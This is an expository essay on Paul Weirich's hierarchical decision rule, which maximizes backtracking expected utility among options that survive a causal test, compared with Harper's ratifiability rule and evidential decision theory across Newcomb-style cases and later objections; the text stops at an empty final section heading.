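# Weirich's hierarchical maximization of two kinds of expected utility

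## The problem: choices that give evidence against themselves

Paul Weirich's *Hierarchical Maximization of Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1988) proposes a decision rule for cases in which choosing an option gives the agent evidence that a different option is better. The rule first discards every option that fails a causal test. It then picks the remaining option with the highest "backtracking" expected utility, which evaluates an option together with the earlier circumstances that would go with it.

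Expected utility is the standard way to score an option whose results are uncertain. The agent gives each possible outcome a utility, a number for how much the agent values it, and then takes an average in which likelier outcomes count for more. Decision theorists disagree about which probabilities belong in that average. Evidential decision theory uses the probability of each state of the world given that the agent chooses the option. Causal decision theory uses the probability that the state would obtain if the agent took the option, and it holds the past fixed. For an option o and possible states s, the formulas are:

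- Conditional expected utility (evidential): V(o) = Σ P(s | o) × U(o, s)
- Causal expected utility: EU(o) = Σ P(o > s) × U(o, s)

U(o, s) is the utility of taking o in state s, and "o > s" means "if the agent were to take o, s would obtain". The choice of formula usually makes no difference. Studying for an exam is evidence that a student will pass, because studying helps the student pass. But one event can be evidence for another without influencing it. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is a reason to expect heads on the next toss, though the first toss does not affect the second.

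Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, turns this gap into a conflict. An agent may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would take both.

| | Prediction: one box | Prediction: two boxes |
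| --- | --- | --- |
| Opaque box alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time whichever option the agent chooses, and each dollar adds one unit of utility. The conditional expected utility of taking one box is 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000, and that of taking two boxes is 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000, so evidential decision theory favors one box. For the causal calculation, let p be the agent's probability that the predictor foresaw one box. The agent's choice cannot change the prediction, so p is the same for both options. Taking one box then has an expected utility of 1,000,000p and taking two has 1,000,000p + 1,000, so causal decision theory favors two boxes by 1,000 whatever p is.

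One-boxers point out that they end up richer. Weirich's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Causal Decision Theory*, gives the causal theorist's answer that the problem rewards irrationality, and that an agent who gets the million would still have done better by taking both boxes, even if the predictor is certain to be right. Weirich (1986), in *Decisions in Dynamic Settings*, also starts from the causal reading of expected utility. He thinks causal decision theory is basically right but has a fault, and his rule is meant to repair it rather than to find a compromise between one-boxers and two-boxers.

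### Death in Damascus

The fault does not show up in Newcomb's problem, because an agent who decides to take both boxes has no reason to reconsider. The agent then expects the opaque box to be empty, but still expects to get $1,000 more by taking both boxes than by taking only the opaque one.

Allan Gibbard and William Harper found a less comfortable case in an old story, which Armendt (2019) quotes in full in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*. A man in Damascus meets Death, who promises to come for him the next day. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him, because the appointment was there all along. Gibbard and Harper add that the man knows Death works from an appointment book, made up weeks ahead from highly reliable predictions, and that a person dies only if the book lists the city he will be in.

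Suppose he starts by thinking that the book probably names Damascus. Causal decision theory then favors Aleppo. But as he becomes confident that he will go to Aleppo, he also grows confident that the predictors foresaw it, and now Damascus looks safer. If he switches to Damascus, the same thing happens in reverse. This is decision instability, because settling on either city gives him evidence that he should be in the other.

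Weirich's 1986 paper presents a problem with the same structure but without the story. Before the agent chooses, a predictor adjusts the payoffs based on the psychological disposition that will cause the choice. The agent knows the payoffs, is certain that the predictor is accurate, and cannot randomize. Thought takes no time, so the agent learns nothing from time passing during deliberation. In the illustrative payoffs below, A is staying in Damascus, B is going to Aleppo, and dying in Damascus is slightly less bad than dying in Aleppo.

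| | Prediction: A | Prediction: B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 0 |

If p is the probability that the predictor foresaw A, the causal expected utility of A is p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 9p, and that of B is 10p. A has the higher utility when p is below 10/19, or about 0.53. Choosing A raises p to 1, where B has the higher utility, 10 to 1, and choosing B lowers p to 0, where A has the higher utility, 10 to 0.

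Evidential decision theory favors A, because it compares the 1 that goes with choosing A to the 0 that goes with choosing B. Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, reports that the philosopher Reed Richter took cases like this to show that evidential decision theory is clearly superior. Even a small bonus for staying in Damascus, such as a chance for the man to visit his mother, is enough for an evidential theorist to decide, while the causal theorist keeps going back and forth.

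Weirich agrees with Richter that A is the rational choice but disagrees about the theory. He thinks A is rational even though choosing it makes B look better, because choosing B would make B look bad. He admits that such intuitions are open to dispute, but they are common enough that he wants a rule to accommodate them.

### Ratifiability and Harper's rule

The usual tool for analyzing instability is ratifiability. Richard Jeffrey introduced it so that evidential decision theory, which he developed, would recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Jeffrey distinguished a decision from the act it selects. A decision is ratifiable if that act has maximum expected utility given the probabilities the agent would have after settling on the decision. An agent who has settled on taking one box is already confident about the prediction,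 and given that confidence, the act of taking both boxes has higher expected utility. So only the decision to take both boxes is ratifiable.

Harper moves the idea of ratifiability into causal decision theory, and evaluates an option on the supposition that the agent takes it, rather than decides to take it. EU_o(o') is the conditional causal expected utility of o' given o. To compute it, the agent first updates on choosing o, which may change what the agent believes about the prediction. The agent then holds those new beliefs fixed and asks how well o' would do. An option o is ratifiable if and only if EU_o(o) ≥ EU_o(o') for every available option o'.

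In Death in Damascus, EU_A(A) = 1 and EU_A(B) = 10, so A is not ratifiable. EU_B(B) = 0 and EU_B(A) = 10, so B is not ratifiable either.

The definition draws on both kinds of expected utility. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, points out that when the agent's options have no influence on the states, EU_o(o) equals V(o), the evidential theorist's score for o. But evidential decision theory scores each rival option by the evidence that choosing that rival would provide, whereas the test for ratifiability scores every rival by the evidence that choosing o provides.

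Harper's rule is to choose, from the ratifiable options, one with maximum causal expected utility. As Weirich reads it, the agent computes that utility at the last moment for deliberation, just before acting. Harper concedes that restricting the choice to ratifiable options is radical, since it can exclude the option with the highest causal expected utility overall. He defends the restriction by arguing that an agent who commits to an unratifiable option thereby gets evidence that the commitment is a mistake.

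A rule that chooses only from ratifiable options gives no answer when there are none. To provide one, Harper borrows from game theory and lets the agent adopt a mixed strategy, which leaves the choice to a random device with set probabilities. He assumes that Death can foresee which mixture the man adopts but not the device's outcome. Suppose meeting Death has utility −100 and escaping has utility 0. Tossing a fair coin then gives the man an expected utility of −50 wherever Death goes. If he weights the coin toward Damascus, Death will go to Damascus, and the man's expected utility will fall below −50. Given that he tosses a fair coin, he has no reason to prefer either city to the toss, so the toss is ratifiable.

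A fair coin can also work with the uneven payoffs in the table. Weirich's version of the argument assumes a predictor who cares only about being right, and such a predictor gains nothing by favoring either city when the agent uses a fair coin. If the agent who adopts the coin assigns probability 10/19 to the prediction of A, then A, B and the coin all have an expected utility of about 5.3, so no option is better than the coin.

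Besides breaking a deadlock, mixtures can raise the expected payoff. Harper discusses a case of Richter's in which the agent expects a partner to make the same choice. If both choose A, each gets 10. If they choose differently, each gets 100, and if both choose B, each loses 1,000. Richter thought it was clear that the agent should choose A, but A is unratifiable. Harper answers that the agent should choose A with probability 0.9244. If the partner adopts the same mixture, each can expect 16.8, compared with 10 if both choose A for certain.

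### Weirich's complaints

All this depends on the agent being able to randomize. Weirich objects that some agents can't, perhaps because their world is deterministic or because trying carries a heavy penalty. In his 1985 version of the story, Death would learn of any attempt to randomize and break off his appointments to hunt the man down. If A and B are the only options, neither is ratifiable, and Harper's rule gives no answer.

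Harper calls cases with no ratifiable option "genuinely pathological" and is content for causal decision theory to recommend nothing in them. He also thinks they are rarer than they seem. Suppose an ideal reasoner starts to lean toward Damascus. He notices that this makes Aleppo look better, leans back toward it, and ends up evenly balanced between the two. If something then forces him to choose, he is equally likely to choose either city, so his deliberation has the same effect as tossing a coin. Game theorists already accept that some zero-sum games have no equilibrium without mixed strategies, and they don't consider this an objection to the concept of equilibrium.

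Weirich answers that some choices in these cases are intuitively rational, and that a comprehensive rule ought to yield them. This seems right. The man without a coin still has to be in some city when Death arrives, and calling his problem pathological doesn't help him choose one. Armendt, who defends causal decision theory, thinks a ban on randomizing is a restrictive condition to impose from outside, but he too warns against "solving" a decision problem by adding options to it. The weak point in Weirich's answer is its reliance on intuition, because someone who doesn't share the intuition that A is the rational choice has less reason to want a rule that selects it.

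Weirich's other complaint is about how Harper's rule chooses when several options are ratifiable, and it does not depend on whether the agent can randomize. He illustrates it with Brian Skyrms's Nice Demon problem, in which a predictor rewards the agent for acting as predicted, with a larger reward for B.

| | Prediction: A | Prediction: B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2 |

Both options are ratifiable, because given A the agent expects 1 from A and nothing from B, and given B the agent expects 2 from B and nothing from A. Harper's rule therefore compares them by their causal expected utility just before the choice, which is p for A and 2(1 − p) for B, where p is again the probability that the predictor foresaw A. The rule selects A whenever p exceeds 2/3. If p is 0.9, A scores 0.9 and B scores 0.2, so the agent chooses A and gets 1, despite having been certain all along that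 choosing B would come with a payoff of 2.

Weirich argues that expected utilities calculated at the last moment of deliberation are out of date once the agent has decided, because they leave out what the agent learns from deciding. He thinks a method for choosing among ratifiable options should use the information the agent expects to have on taking each one. He allows that Harper's recommendation may be plausible if thought takes time, so his objection fully applies only under the idealization that thought is instantaneous.

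Longer deliberation does not generally remove the difference between the two kinds of expected utility. Skyrms uses the Nice Demon, with the same starting probability of 0.9, to prove this for agents whose beliefs stay coherent and whose probabilities for the prediction given each option change continuously. If the agent settles on A, the causal expected utilities of A and B end at 1 and 0, while the conditional ones stay at 1 and 2. Skyrms adds that an agent who knows in advance that she will maximize expected utility knows that she will take both of Newcomb's boxes, since that is the only ratifiable act. For agents with this much self-knowledge, the hard cases are ones like the Nice Demon.

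A strict causal theorist could object that preferring B amounts to one-boxing. If the demon has very probably bet on A already, an agent who takes B gives up a likely prize for the sake of good news about the past. But given that the agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem, taking both would be better by $1,000, whereas given that the agent takes B, switching to A would be worth nothing. B therefore passes a causal test that one-boxing fails, and the news it brings matters only for choosing between B and another option that also passes. Even so, causal expected utility alone does not favor B when p is 0.9, and Weirich acknowledged in 1988 that his general solution takes him outside "the confines of pure causal decision theory".

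## How to apply the rule, and Weirich's reasons for it

Weirich states the rule in full in his 1986 paper. To apply it, an agent goes through four steps:

1. For every pair of options o and o', compute EU_o(o'), the conditional causal expected utility of o' given o, and put the results in a table.
2. Use the table to trace the paths of weak improvement. A path leads from o' to o if some series of options starts with o' and ends with o, and each option after the first is at least as good as the one before it, on the supposition that the agent chooses the one before it.
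3. Strike out every opposed option. An option o' opposes o if o' is better than o on the supposition that the agent chooses o, and no path leads from o' back to o.
4. From the options that remain, choose one with the highest backtracking expected utility.

The formula for the table is:

- Conditional causal expected utility: EU_o(o') = Σ P_o(o' > s) × U_o(o', s)

P_o and U_o are the agent's probabilities and utilities supposing that the agent chooses o. Under this supposition, the past, including the prediction, may vary to fit that choice. The conditional o' > s then holds that past fixed.

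In most decisions this procedure gives the same answer as ordinary causal decision theory. If choosing an option gives the agent no evidence about how well the options would turn out, then EU_o(o') is the same whichever o the agent supposes. No path can then lead from a better option to a worse one. The best option therefore opposes all the worse ones, and backtracking expected utility can only break ties.

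### The Shell Game

Weirich's most revealing example is the Shell Game, which he takes from Skyrms's *Pragmatics and Empiricism* (1984). The setting is the same as in his version of Death in Damascus, so the agent cannot randomize.

| | Prediction: A | Prediction: B | Prediction: C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 200 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 20 |

Because the agent is certain of the predictor's accuracy, the payoff table is also the table of conditional causal expected utilities. Each column gives the expected utilities of the three options on the supposition that the agent chooses the option predicted in that column. In the middle column, for instance, EU_B(A) = 0, EU_B(B) = 10 and EU_B(C) = 100.

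A is the only ratifiable option. Given A, no other option is better than A. Given B, C is worth 100 and B is worth 10. Given C, B is worth 200 and C is worth 20. These improvements form a path from B to C and another back to B, so neither option opposes the other. A does not oppose them either, because it is worth nothing given B or given C. All three options are unopposed, so the agent strikes out none of them.

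The choice then depends on backtracking expected utility, which here equals the payoff each option brings when the predictor has foreseen it. These payoffs are 1 for A, 10 for B and 20 for C, so the agent should choose C.

Harper's rule, which considers only ratifiable options, recommends A to an agent who cannot randomize. If the agent can toss a coin between B and C, the toss is ratifiable too. Weirich calculates that the toss is in equilibrium with a predictor who foresees B with probability 2/3 and C with probability 1/3. With those probabilities, B, C and the toss are each worth about 73, and A is worth nothing. Harper's rule then ranks the toss above A, unless the agent is nearly certain at the last moment that the predictor foresaw A.

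Weirich treats it as intuitively clear that C is the rational choice for an agent without a coin. Others share at least the intuition that A is not required. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a case where a person can open one of two boxes and be sure of at least a dollar, or open neither and get one cent. If the predictor foresaw that the person would open neither, both boxes are empty. Opening neither is the only ratifiable option, but Schwarz finds it clear that it is not the only rational one. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, use a version of the Shell Game in which the middle column pays 0, 9 and 10 and the last column 0, 10 and 9. They too deny that the agent must take the ratifiable option and its $1, unless the agent is already highly confident of choosing it and so expects the other shells to be empty.

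Weirich makes no such exception. Skyrms gave each option in the Shell Game a starting probability of one third, which gives causal expected utilities of 1/3 for A, 70 for B and 40 for C. Weirich's rule does not use these figures when the predictor is certain to be accurate. He assumes an agent who knows all a priori truths, and argues that the starting probabilities would reflect such an agent's irrational tendencies to choose A and B. Not everyone shares the intuition about C, though. Weirich notes that Ellery Eells, in a 1985 reply to him, described a similar problem and reached the opposite judgment.

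A survives the causal test only if the predictor is nearly perfect. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time whichever option the agent chooses, and the errors fall equally on the other two options. Given A, the expected utility of A is 0.9, but that of B is 0.05 × 10 + 0.05 × 200 = 10.5. No path leads from B back to A, because A is worth only 0.05 given B or given C. So B opposes A, and the agent strikes A out. B and C still lead to each other, and the agent chooses C because its backtracking expected utility is 23, compared with 19 for B. When errors fall this way, A survives only if the predictor is right at least 99.1% of the time.

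### Why some option always survives

Unlike Harper's test, Weirich's never rules out every option if the number of options is finite. Weirich proves that in this case at least one option is unopposed.

The search can start with any option, o1. If no option opposes o1, the search is over. Otherwise some option o2 opposes it, which means that o2 is better than o1 given o1, and that no path leads from o2 back to o1. So o1 does not oppose o2, because o1 would then have to be better than o2 given o2, and that single improvement would be a path from o2 to o1.

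Suppose that o3 opposes o2. By definition, no path leads from o3 to o2. No path leads from o3 to o1 either, because o2 is better than o1 given o1, so any such path could be extended to o2. Therefore neither o1 nor o2 can oppose o3, for the same reason that o1 could not oppose o2. If some o4 opposes o3, the argument repeats. Each new opponent must be an option that has not yet appeared, so in a problem with n options the search reaches an unopposed option after at most n − 1 moves.

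The restriction to finite problems matters because, if an agent can name any whole number and receive that many dollars, the next number up always opposes the one named, and no option survives. The proof also allows ties. In Spencer and Wells's version of the Shell Game, two options share the highest backtracking expected utility, 9, and the rule permits either.

The abstract of the 1988 paper describes the causal stage a little differently. Weirich proposes maximizing backtracking expected utility among the options that are "causally ratifiable", and says he proves that this yields a solution in every finite problem. This can be true only if "ratifiable" has a weaker meaning than it has for Harper. *Stable and Retrievable Options* (Rabinowicz 1989) confirms this, reporting that the 1986 and 1988 papers both require only that an option be "weakly ratifiable". The causal test therefore seems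 to have changed in name but not in strength between the two papers.

### Backtracking expected utility

The formula for the quantity that decides the Shell Game looks much like the one for causal expected utility:

- Backtracking expected utility: EU_back(o) = Σ P(o ⇒ s) × U(o, s)

The expression "o ⇒ s" is a conditional like "o > s", and Weirich uses one sign for both and explains in words how to read each. But where "o > s" keeps the whole past fixed, "o ⇒ s" requires the agent to remove some of it first. (Replacing P with P_o in this formula would make no difference, because supposing o in the backtracking way already brings in the same altered past.)

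The agent removes every feature of the past whose merits are not independent of the merits of the options. The usual example is the agent's disposition to choose a particular option. In the Shell Game, a disposition to choose C is worth having only if the agent will choose C, and choosing C is best only given some facts about what the agent was disposed to do. So the agent removes the disposition and the prediction based on it. This backtracking takes the agent to a moment that Weirich calls the independence point. From there the agent adds the option and reconstructs events forward, following causal laws except where the option requires a violation. In the reconstruction for C, the agent acquires a disposition to choose C, the predictor detects it and sets the payoffs accordingly, and the agent chooses C and gets 20.

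Conditional expected utility also gives 20 for C, because an agent who learns that he has chosen C is then certain that the predictor foresaw it. The two quantities agree for the other options too, because whenever the agent knows that the predictor is accurate, both equal the payoff an option brings when the predictor has foreseen it. The evidential theorist lets the prediction vary with the option because the choice is evidence about the prediction, whereas Weirich does so because he would otherwise be judging an option against a past whose merits depend on that option.

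The definition of conditional expected utility uses the ratio P(s & o)/P(o), which is undefined if the agent is certain he won't choose o. The definition of backtracking expected utility instead uses the probability of a conditional, which an agent can assess even for an option he is sure he will reject.

An invented addition to the Shell Game shows how Weirich's scores could also differ from conditional expected utilities. Suppose that a happy childhood is worth 50 to the agent whatever the agent now chooses, and that 90% of people who choose A had one, compared with 10% of those who choose B or C. Under conditional expected utility, the childhood counts in A's favor, so the scores are 46 for A, 15 for B and 25 for C. On the natural reading of Weirich's definition, the childhood lies before the independence point and has no bearing on which option is best, so its probability is the same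 for every option. If that probability is one half, each option gains 25, and C still scores highest, with 45 against 35 for B and 26 for A.

That reading depends on a judgment about independence. Weirich admits that he has no full theory of independence, says that providing one is beyond the scope of his paper, and limits himself to cases where intuitions about it are fairly clear. The gap matters because the 1986 definition seems to mishandle a simple case from his later Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. There he warns that an agent on the edge of a cliff should not suppose that if she were to jump, she would have a parachute. Yet the definition seems to remove features like the parachute, since wearing one is worthwhile only if she will jump, and jumping is worthwhile only if she is wearing one. Presumably the absence of a parachute should stay fixed because she knows about it,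 whereas the agent in the Shell Game does not know the prediction before choosing. But the definition includes no condition about what the agent knows. The problem also affects the causal test, because P_o uses the same backtracking supposition.

### The argument from two goals

Weirich supports the rule with an argument about optimality as well as intuitions about cases. He first asks what makes a choice optimal, then adapts the answer to uncertainty by replacing utilities with expected utilities. He considers two familiar accounts of optimality. Both hold that a choice is optimal if no other option has a better outcome, and that an option's outcome is the possible world that would obtain if the agent realized it. They disagree about how to find that world.

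On the account that Weirich calls consequentialism, the past stays fixed and options differ only in their consequences. This account underlies causal decision theory. Weirich argues that it is flawed because it judges options only relative to the past. Suppose that the agent in the Shell Game was disposed to choose A and the predictor noticed. Given that past, A is the best option, since B and C yield nothing. The disposition and the choice are each best given the other, but together they yield only 1, while being disposed to choose C and choosing it yields 20. So A is optimal given the circumstances but not optimal overall. In the 1988 abstract, Weirich cites this distinction, between "optimality and conditional optimality", as the intuitive support for the rule.

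Weirich calls the other account holism. It avoids this fault by evaluating each option together with the past reconstructed for it. But it repeats what Weirich regards as the mistake of evidential decision theory, which is to give too little weight to what an option causes.

He concludes that decision has more than one goal and that each account is wrong to include only one. Consequentialism's goal is to make the consequences of one's choice as good as possible, and holism's is to make one's entire life as good as possible. His compromise gives strict priority to consequences. Each option comes with its own past, and the agent judges the option's consequences relative to that past. An optimal choice must first have the best consequences by this standard, and among the choices that do, it must belong to the best life.

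A variant of the Shell Game helps test whether the argument supports putting consequences first. In this variant, B pays 50 instead of 10 if the predictor foresaw B, and 15 instead of 200 if the predictor foresaw C. B now has the highest backtracking expected utility, 50 to C's 20. But C pays 100 if the predictor foresaw B, and no option pays more than C if the predictor foresaw C, so C opposes B. Under Weirich's order, the agent chooses C and gets 20.

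The argument for this result is that C never pays less than B, whatever the prediction, and usually pays more. That would still be true if both options paid a million more when the predictor foresaw B. Under a rule that traded off the two goals, the agent would switch to B once the added sum was large enough. Someone who accepts the causal argument has no reason to switch, however large the sum, so for that person strict priority is the right structure. Weirich relies here on what he calls familiar arguments against evidential decision theory, so he gives readers who think the agent should take B for the million no new reason to change their minds.

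In the original Shell Game, B and C pass the causal test even though only A has the best consequences relative to its own past. Weirich argues that an option can satisfy the goal of good consequences without attaining it, if pursuing the goal from that option is futile. An agent who moves from C to B for better consequences then has the same reason to move back to C. This explains why the possibility of moving to B doesn't count against C, but it does not yet explain why C should rank equally with A, which attains the goal.

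The best reply is probably that the goal of good consequences never gives an agent who supposes she chooses B or C a reason to switch to A, because A is worth nothing on either supposition. She has such a reason to favor A only if she supposes she chooses A. Spencer and Wells give this reply some independent support by arguing that being ratifiable does not make an option more choiceworthy. They are arguing against any rule that ranks every ratifiable option above every unratifiable one, which Weirich's rule doesn't do.

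A causal theorist could still deny that the whole life matters to the choice. In his encyclopedia entry, Weirich says that it may be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box in Newcomb's problem, even though taking one box is irrational when the time comes. The second judgment is about what he calls conditional rationality, which takes the agent's present circumstances as given, including any that result from past mistakes. A critic could likewise say of the Shell Game that the 20 that goes with C is a reason to have become someone who chooses C, but not a reason to choose it now. Weirich's 1986 argument depends on the stronger claim that the merits of the disposition bear on the choice itself, at least when consequences do not narrow the options to one.

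## What the rule recommends, and the objections

In Newcomb's problem, the rule recommends taking both boxes, because considering consequences eliminates the other option. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, then on the supposition that the agent takes one box, one box is worth $990,000 and both are worth $991,000. On the supposition that the agent takes both, the figures are $10,000 and $11,000. Taking both boxes is better on either supposition, so it opposes taking one. One-boxing has the higher backtracking expected utility, $990,000 against $11,000, but the agent eliminates it before making that comparison. Considering consequences also leaves just one option in any other problem where a single option causally dominates all the others.

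These figures come from applying Weirich's definitions. His 1986 paper works through only the Shell Game, Death in Damascus and the Nice Demon. In Death in Damascus, A and B lead to each other, so neither is eliminated, and the rule recommends A by 1 to 0. In the Nice Demon, both options are ratifiable, and the rule recommends B by 2 to 1.

Weirich's definitions also apply to the Frustrater, a case Spencer and Wells devised later. An agent who cannot randomize may take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. The boxes hold $100 between them, and a reliable predictor has divided the money to frustrate the agent.

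| | Prediction: A | Prediction: B | Prediction: envelope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Box A | $0 | $100 | $50 |
| Box B | $100 | $0 | $50 |
| Envelope | $40 | $40 | $40 |

Causal expected utility never favors the envelope. Whatever the agent believes, the expected utilities of the two boxes add up to 100, so at least one is 50 or more. Spencer and Wells hold that the agent should take the envelope anyway.

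Weirich's rule gives the same answer if the agent is certain that the predictor is accurate. Given that the agent takes the envelope, each box is worth 50 and the envelope is worth 40. Given that the agent takes either box, that box is worth nothing and the envelope is worth 40, so a path leads back to the envelope. All three options survive, and the envelope has the highest backtracking expected utility, 40 against 0 for each box.

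Causal theorists may not need Weirich's second quantity to get this result. In *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, Solomon (2025) argues that causal decision theory recommends a box only if it assumes risk neutrality. Causal theorists can therefore either adopt a risk-averse version of their theory and take the envelope, or dismiss the intuition favoring the envelope on the grounds that risk aversion is irrational.

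### The conflict with dominance

Rabinowicz objects that Weirich's causal test conflicts with dominance, the principle that an agent should not choose an option when another is better in every state that the choice cannot influence. The Semi-Frustrater, another of Spencer and Wells's cases, shows how the conflict can arise.

The agent presses a white or a black button, with either hand, and receives the contents of the box of that color. A predictor has put $100 in the box that it expected the agent not to choose, and nothing in the other. Pressing with the right hand earns an extra $5. But the predictor scanned only half of the agent's brain, so it is right 90% of the time about right-handed presses and only 50% of the time about left-handed ones. These are the conditional causal expected utilities:

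| | Given right-white | Given right-black | Given either left-handed press |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right-white | 15 | 95 | 55 |
| Right-black | 95 | 15 | 55 |
| Left-white | 10 | 90 | 50 |
| Left-black | 90 | 10 | 50 |

Wherever the money is, pressing a button with the right hand pays $5 more than pressing it with the left. Yet left-white is unopposed. Suppose the agent moves from left-white to right-white for the extra $5. Given right-white, right-black is worth 95 and right-white only 15. Given right-black, left-white is worth 90 and right-black only 15, so the path returns to left-white. All four options survive in this way, and the left-handed ones win the second stage, 50 to 15.

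The last step of that path takes the agent to left-white for 90 when right-white would be worth 95. Weirich's definition allows this because each option on a path only has to be at least as good as the one before it, not the best available. Rabinowicz proves that a somewhat stronger requirement, which he calls "moderate" stability, avoids the conflict with dominance. One way to avoid it would be to require each step to go to the best available option, since such a path could never end at a dominated option. But any test that respects dominance must rule out both left-handed options here, which leaves the agent with an expected $15 instead of $50.

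Spencer and Wells would count that as a loss. They think that the agent should press with the left hand and that the dominance principle is false, so they would see the result that Rabinowicz would hold against Weirich's rule as a point in its favor.

Spencer and Wells have to explain why the same reasoning does not support one-boxing, since one-boxers also end up richer. Part of their answer is that one-boxers are lucky to choose in rooms that contain over a million dollars, while two-boxers choose in rooms that contain $1,000. In the Semi-Frustrater, every room contains exactly $105, so Spencer and Wells conclude that right-handers are poorer because they choose badly.

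This seems too quick. The total is the same in every room, but the agent does not control the location of the $100 either. People who press white with the left hand find the $100 there half the time, and those who press it with the right hand find it there a tenth of the time. Anyone who gets $100 with the left hand would have got $105 with the right.

Spencer and Wells also argue from guidance. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can be confident that she will take both boxes and that doing so maximizes causal expected utility. In the Semi-Frustrater, she cannot be confident of both her choice and its maximizing causal expected utility, because expecting to press either button with the right hand makes the other button look better. They conclude that causal expected utility is then irrelevant to what she should do. Weirich's test keeps causal expected utility in such cases, but it reaches a similar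 result because it counts the pursuit of improvements as futile when it leads back to the start.

Spencer (2019), in *Rational Monism and Rational Pluralism*, considers the same case without the black options. Right-white then dominates left-white, the only alternative, and Spencer thinks the agent must choose it. Weirich's rule gives the same verdict, because without the black options no path leads from right-white to left-white. Spencer proves that no theory that ranks options by a quantity whose comparisons don't depend on which other options are available can give both this verdict and the left-handed verdict in the full case. Causal and conditional expected utility are both such quantities. Weirich's rule can give both verdicts because whether an option survives depends on paths through other options.

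A defender of dominance will find this suspicious. Using the right hand earns an extra $5 with or without a black button, and it is hard to see why adding the button should make it reasonable to give up that money. Risk aversion might help in the Frustrater, but it doesn't help here, because using the right hand pays more in every state. The Semi-Frustrater is therefore the better test of whether someone can accept Weirich's rule.

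### Indifference and wishful acting

Rabinowicz has two further objections, which apply to every kind of stability test, including full ratifiability. The first is that such tests violate a condition he calls indifference, which says that two actions are equally choiceworthy if they would lead to the same outcomes whatever state the world is in. The second is that following such tests is a form of "wishful acting". He had already set out to oppose stability tests in an earlier chapter, *Ratifiability and stability*.

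An invented example illustrates both points. An agent can press a button with either hand or decline and take $5. The button pays $10 if a predictor, who is certain to be right, foresaw a left-handed press, and nothing otherwise. In every state, pressing with either hand has the same outcome. Given a left-handed press, pressing with either hand is worth $10, so the left-handed press is ratifiable. Given a right-handed press, pressing is worth nothing and declining is worth $5. No path leads back from declining, because pressing is also worth nothing given that the agent declines. The left-handed press therefore passes Weirich's test, and the right-handed press fails it.

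The term "wishful acting" fits this case well, because using the left hand does nothing to bring about the $10 but is good news about what the predictor did. The objection is especially awkward for Weirich because the first stage of his rule is supposed to be the causal one, yet here it ranks one option above another that has exactly the same effects. He could reply that he deliberately judges each option against the past that would go with it. That would explain the verdict, but a critic who thinks the agent should be indifferent would say it just describes the mistake. In the rule's favor, someone who presses with the right hand is certain to get nothing, and few people would recommend doing that.

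Rabinowicz proposes instead a condition he calls retrievability, which satisfies both dominance and indifference. Neither retrievability nor full stability implies the other, but each implies moderate stability. A rule that required retrievability could therefore reject a ratifiable option, which neither Harper's test nor Weirich's ever does. The name suggests a test of how an option looks to an agent who supposes that she chooses something else. Such a test would treat the two hands alike, because they are worth the same on any supposition.

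### Three Shells and the charge of infinite value

Spencer and Wells object that theories ranking every ratifiable option above every unratifiable one treat ratifiability as infinitely valuable, when in their view it has no value. Their counterexample is Three Shells, the version of the Shell Game in which J, the only ratifiable option, comes with $1, while K and L each come with $9.

If one shares the intuition that the agent need not choose J, this refutes rules that require full ratifiability. One such rule recommends the ratifiable option with the highest conditional expected utility or, if no option is ratifiable, the option with the highest conditional expected utility. Spencer thinks this rule gives the right verdicts in Newcomb's problem and both Frustrater cases, but rejects it because of Three Shells. The table compares this rule with evidential decision theory and Weirich's rule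 for agents who cannot randomize.

| Problem | Evidential decision theory | Ratifiable options first, then conditional expected utility | Weirich's rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newcomb's problem | One box | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| Death in Damascus | A | A | A |
| Nice Demon | B | B | B |
| Frustrater | Envelope | Envelope | Envelope |
| Semi-Frustrater | Left hand | Left hand | Left hand |
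| Three Shells | K or L | J | K or L |

Weirich's rule differs from evidential decision theory only in the first row, and from the simpler ratifiability rule only in the last row. So in these cases the argument for his more complicated causal test depends on the intuition about the shells.

The complaint still partly applies to his weaker test. Suppose J pays $9.10, instead of nothing, when the predictor foresaw K or L. Given K, J is now slightly better than K, and no path leads back, because K and L are still worth nothing given J. So J opposes K, and it opposes L for the same reason. Weirich's rule now requires J, which comes with only $1. If the agent thinks the predictor foresaw either K or L, with equal probability, the rule requires the option that scores worst by both standard measures, since J also has the lowest causal expected utility, 9.10 against 9.50 for each of the others.

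Weirich could avoid this result by letting only the best alternative oppose an option. K and L are each the best alternative given the other, so both would survive and J would lose in the second stage. Some option would still survive in every finite problem, because an agent who keeps moving to the best alternative must eventually return to an option she has already visited. But this would change the rule, and it would still give being unopposed absolute priority over everything in the second stage.

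Spencer and Wells hold that an agent must choose J if she is highly confident that she will, and must not choose it otherwise. Weirich's rule permits K or L in either case. He could dismiss her confidence as an irrational tendency, as he does with the starting probabilities in the Shell Game. That reply is plausible for an ideal agent, but less so for someone who has good evidence about her own habits and knows only that the predictor is usually right.

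Spencer asks more generally why the quantity that rules like these maximize should matter to someone who thinks that only the realization of value matters. He shows that the simpler ratifiability rule is equivalent to maximizing a single number, which is conditional expected utility compressed into a range one unit wide, plus half a unit for ratifiable options and minus half a unit for the rest. The same construction works for Weirich's rule, but it is hard to see why anyone should care about such a number. Weirich can at least answer with his argument from the two goals of good consequences and a good life. Spencer classes Weirich as a fellow "pluralist", someone who denies that a single quantity always makes choices rational.

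### When every option looks wrong

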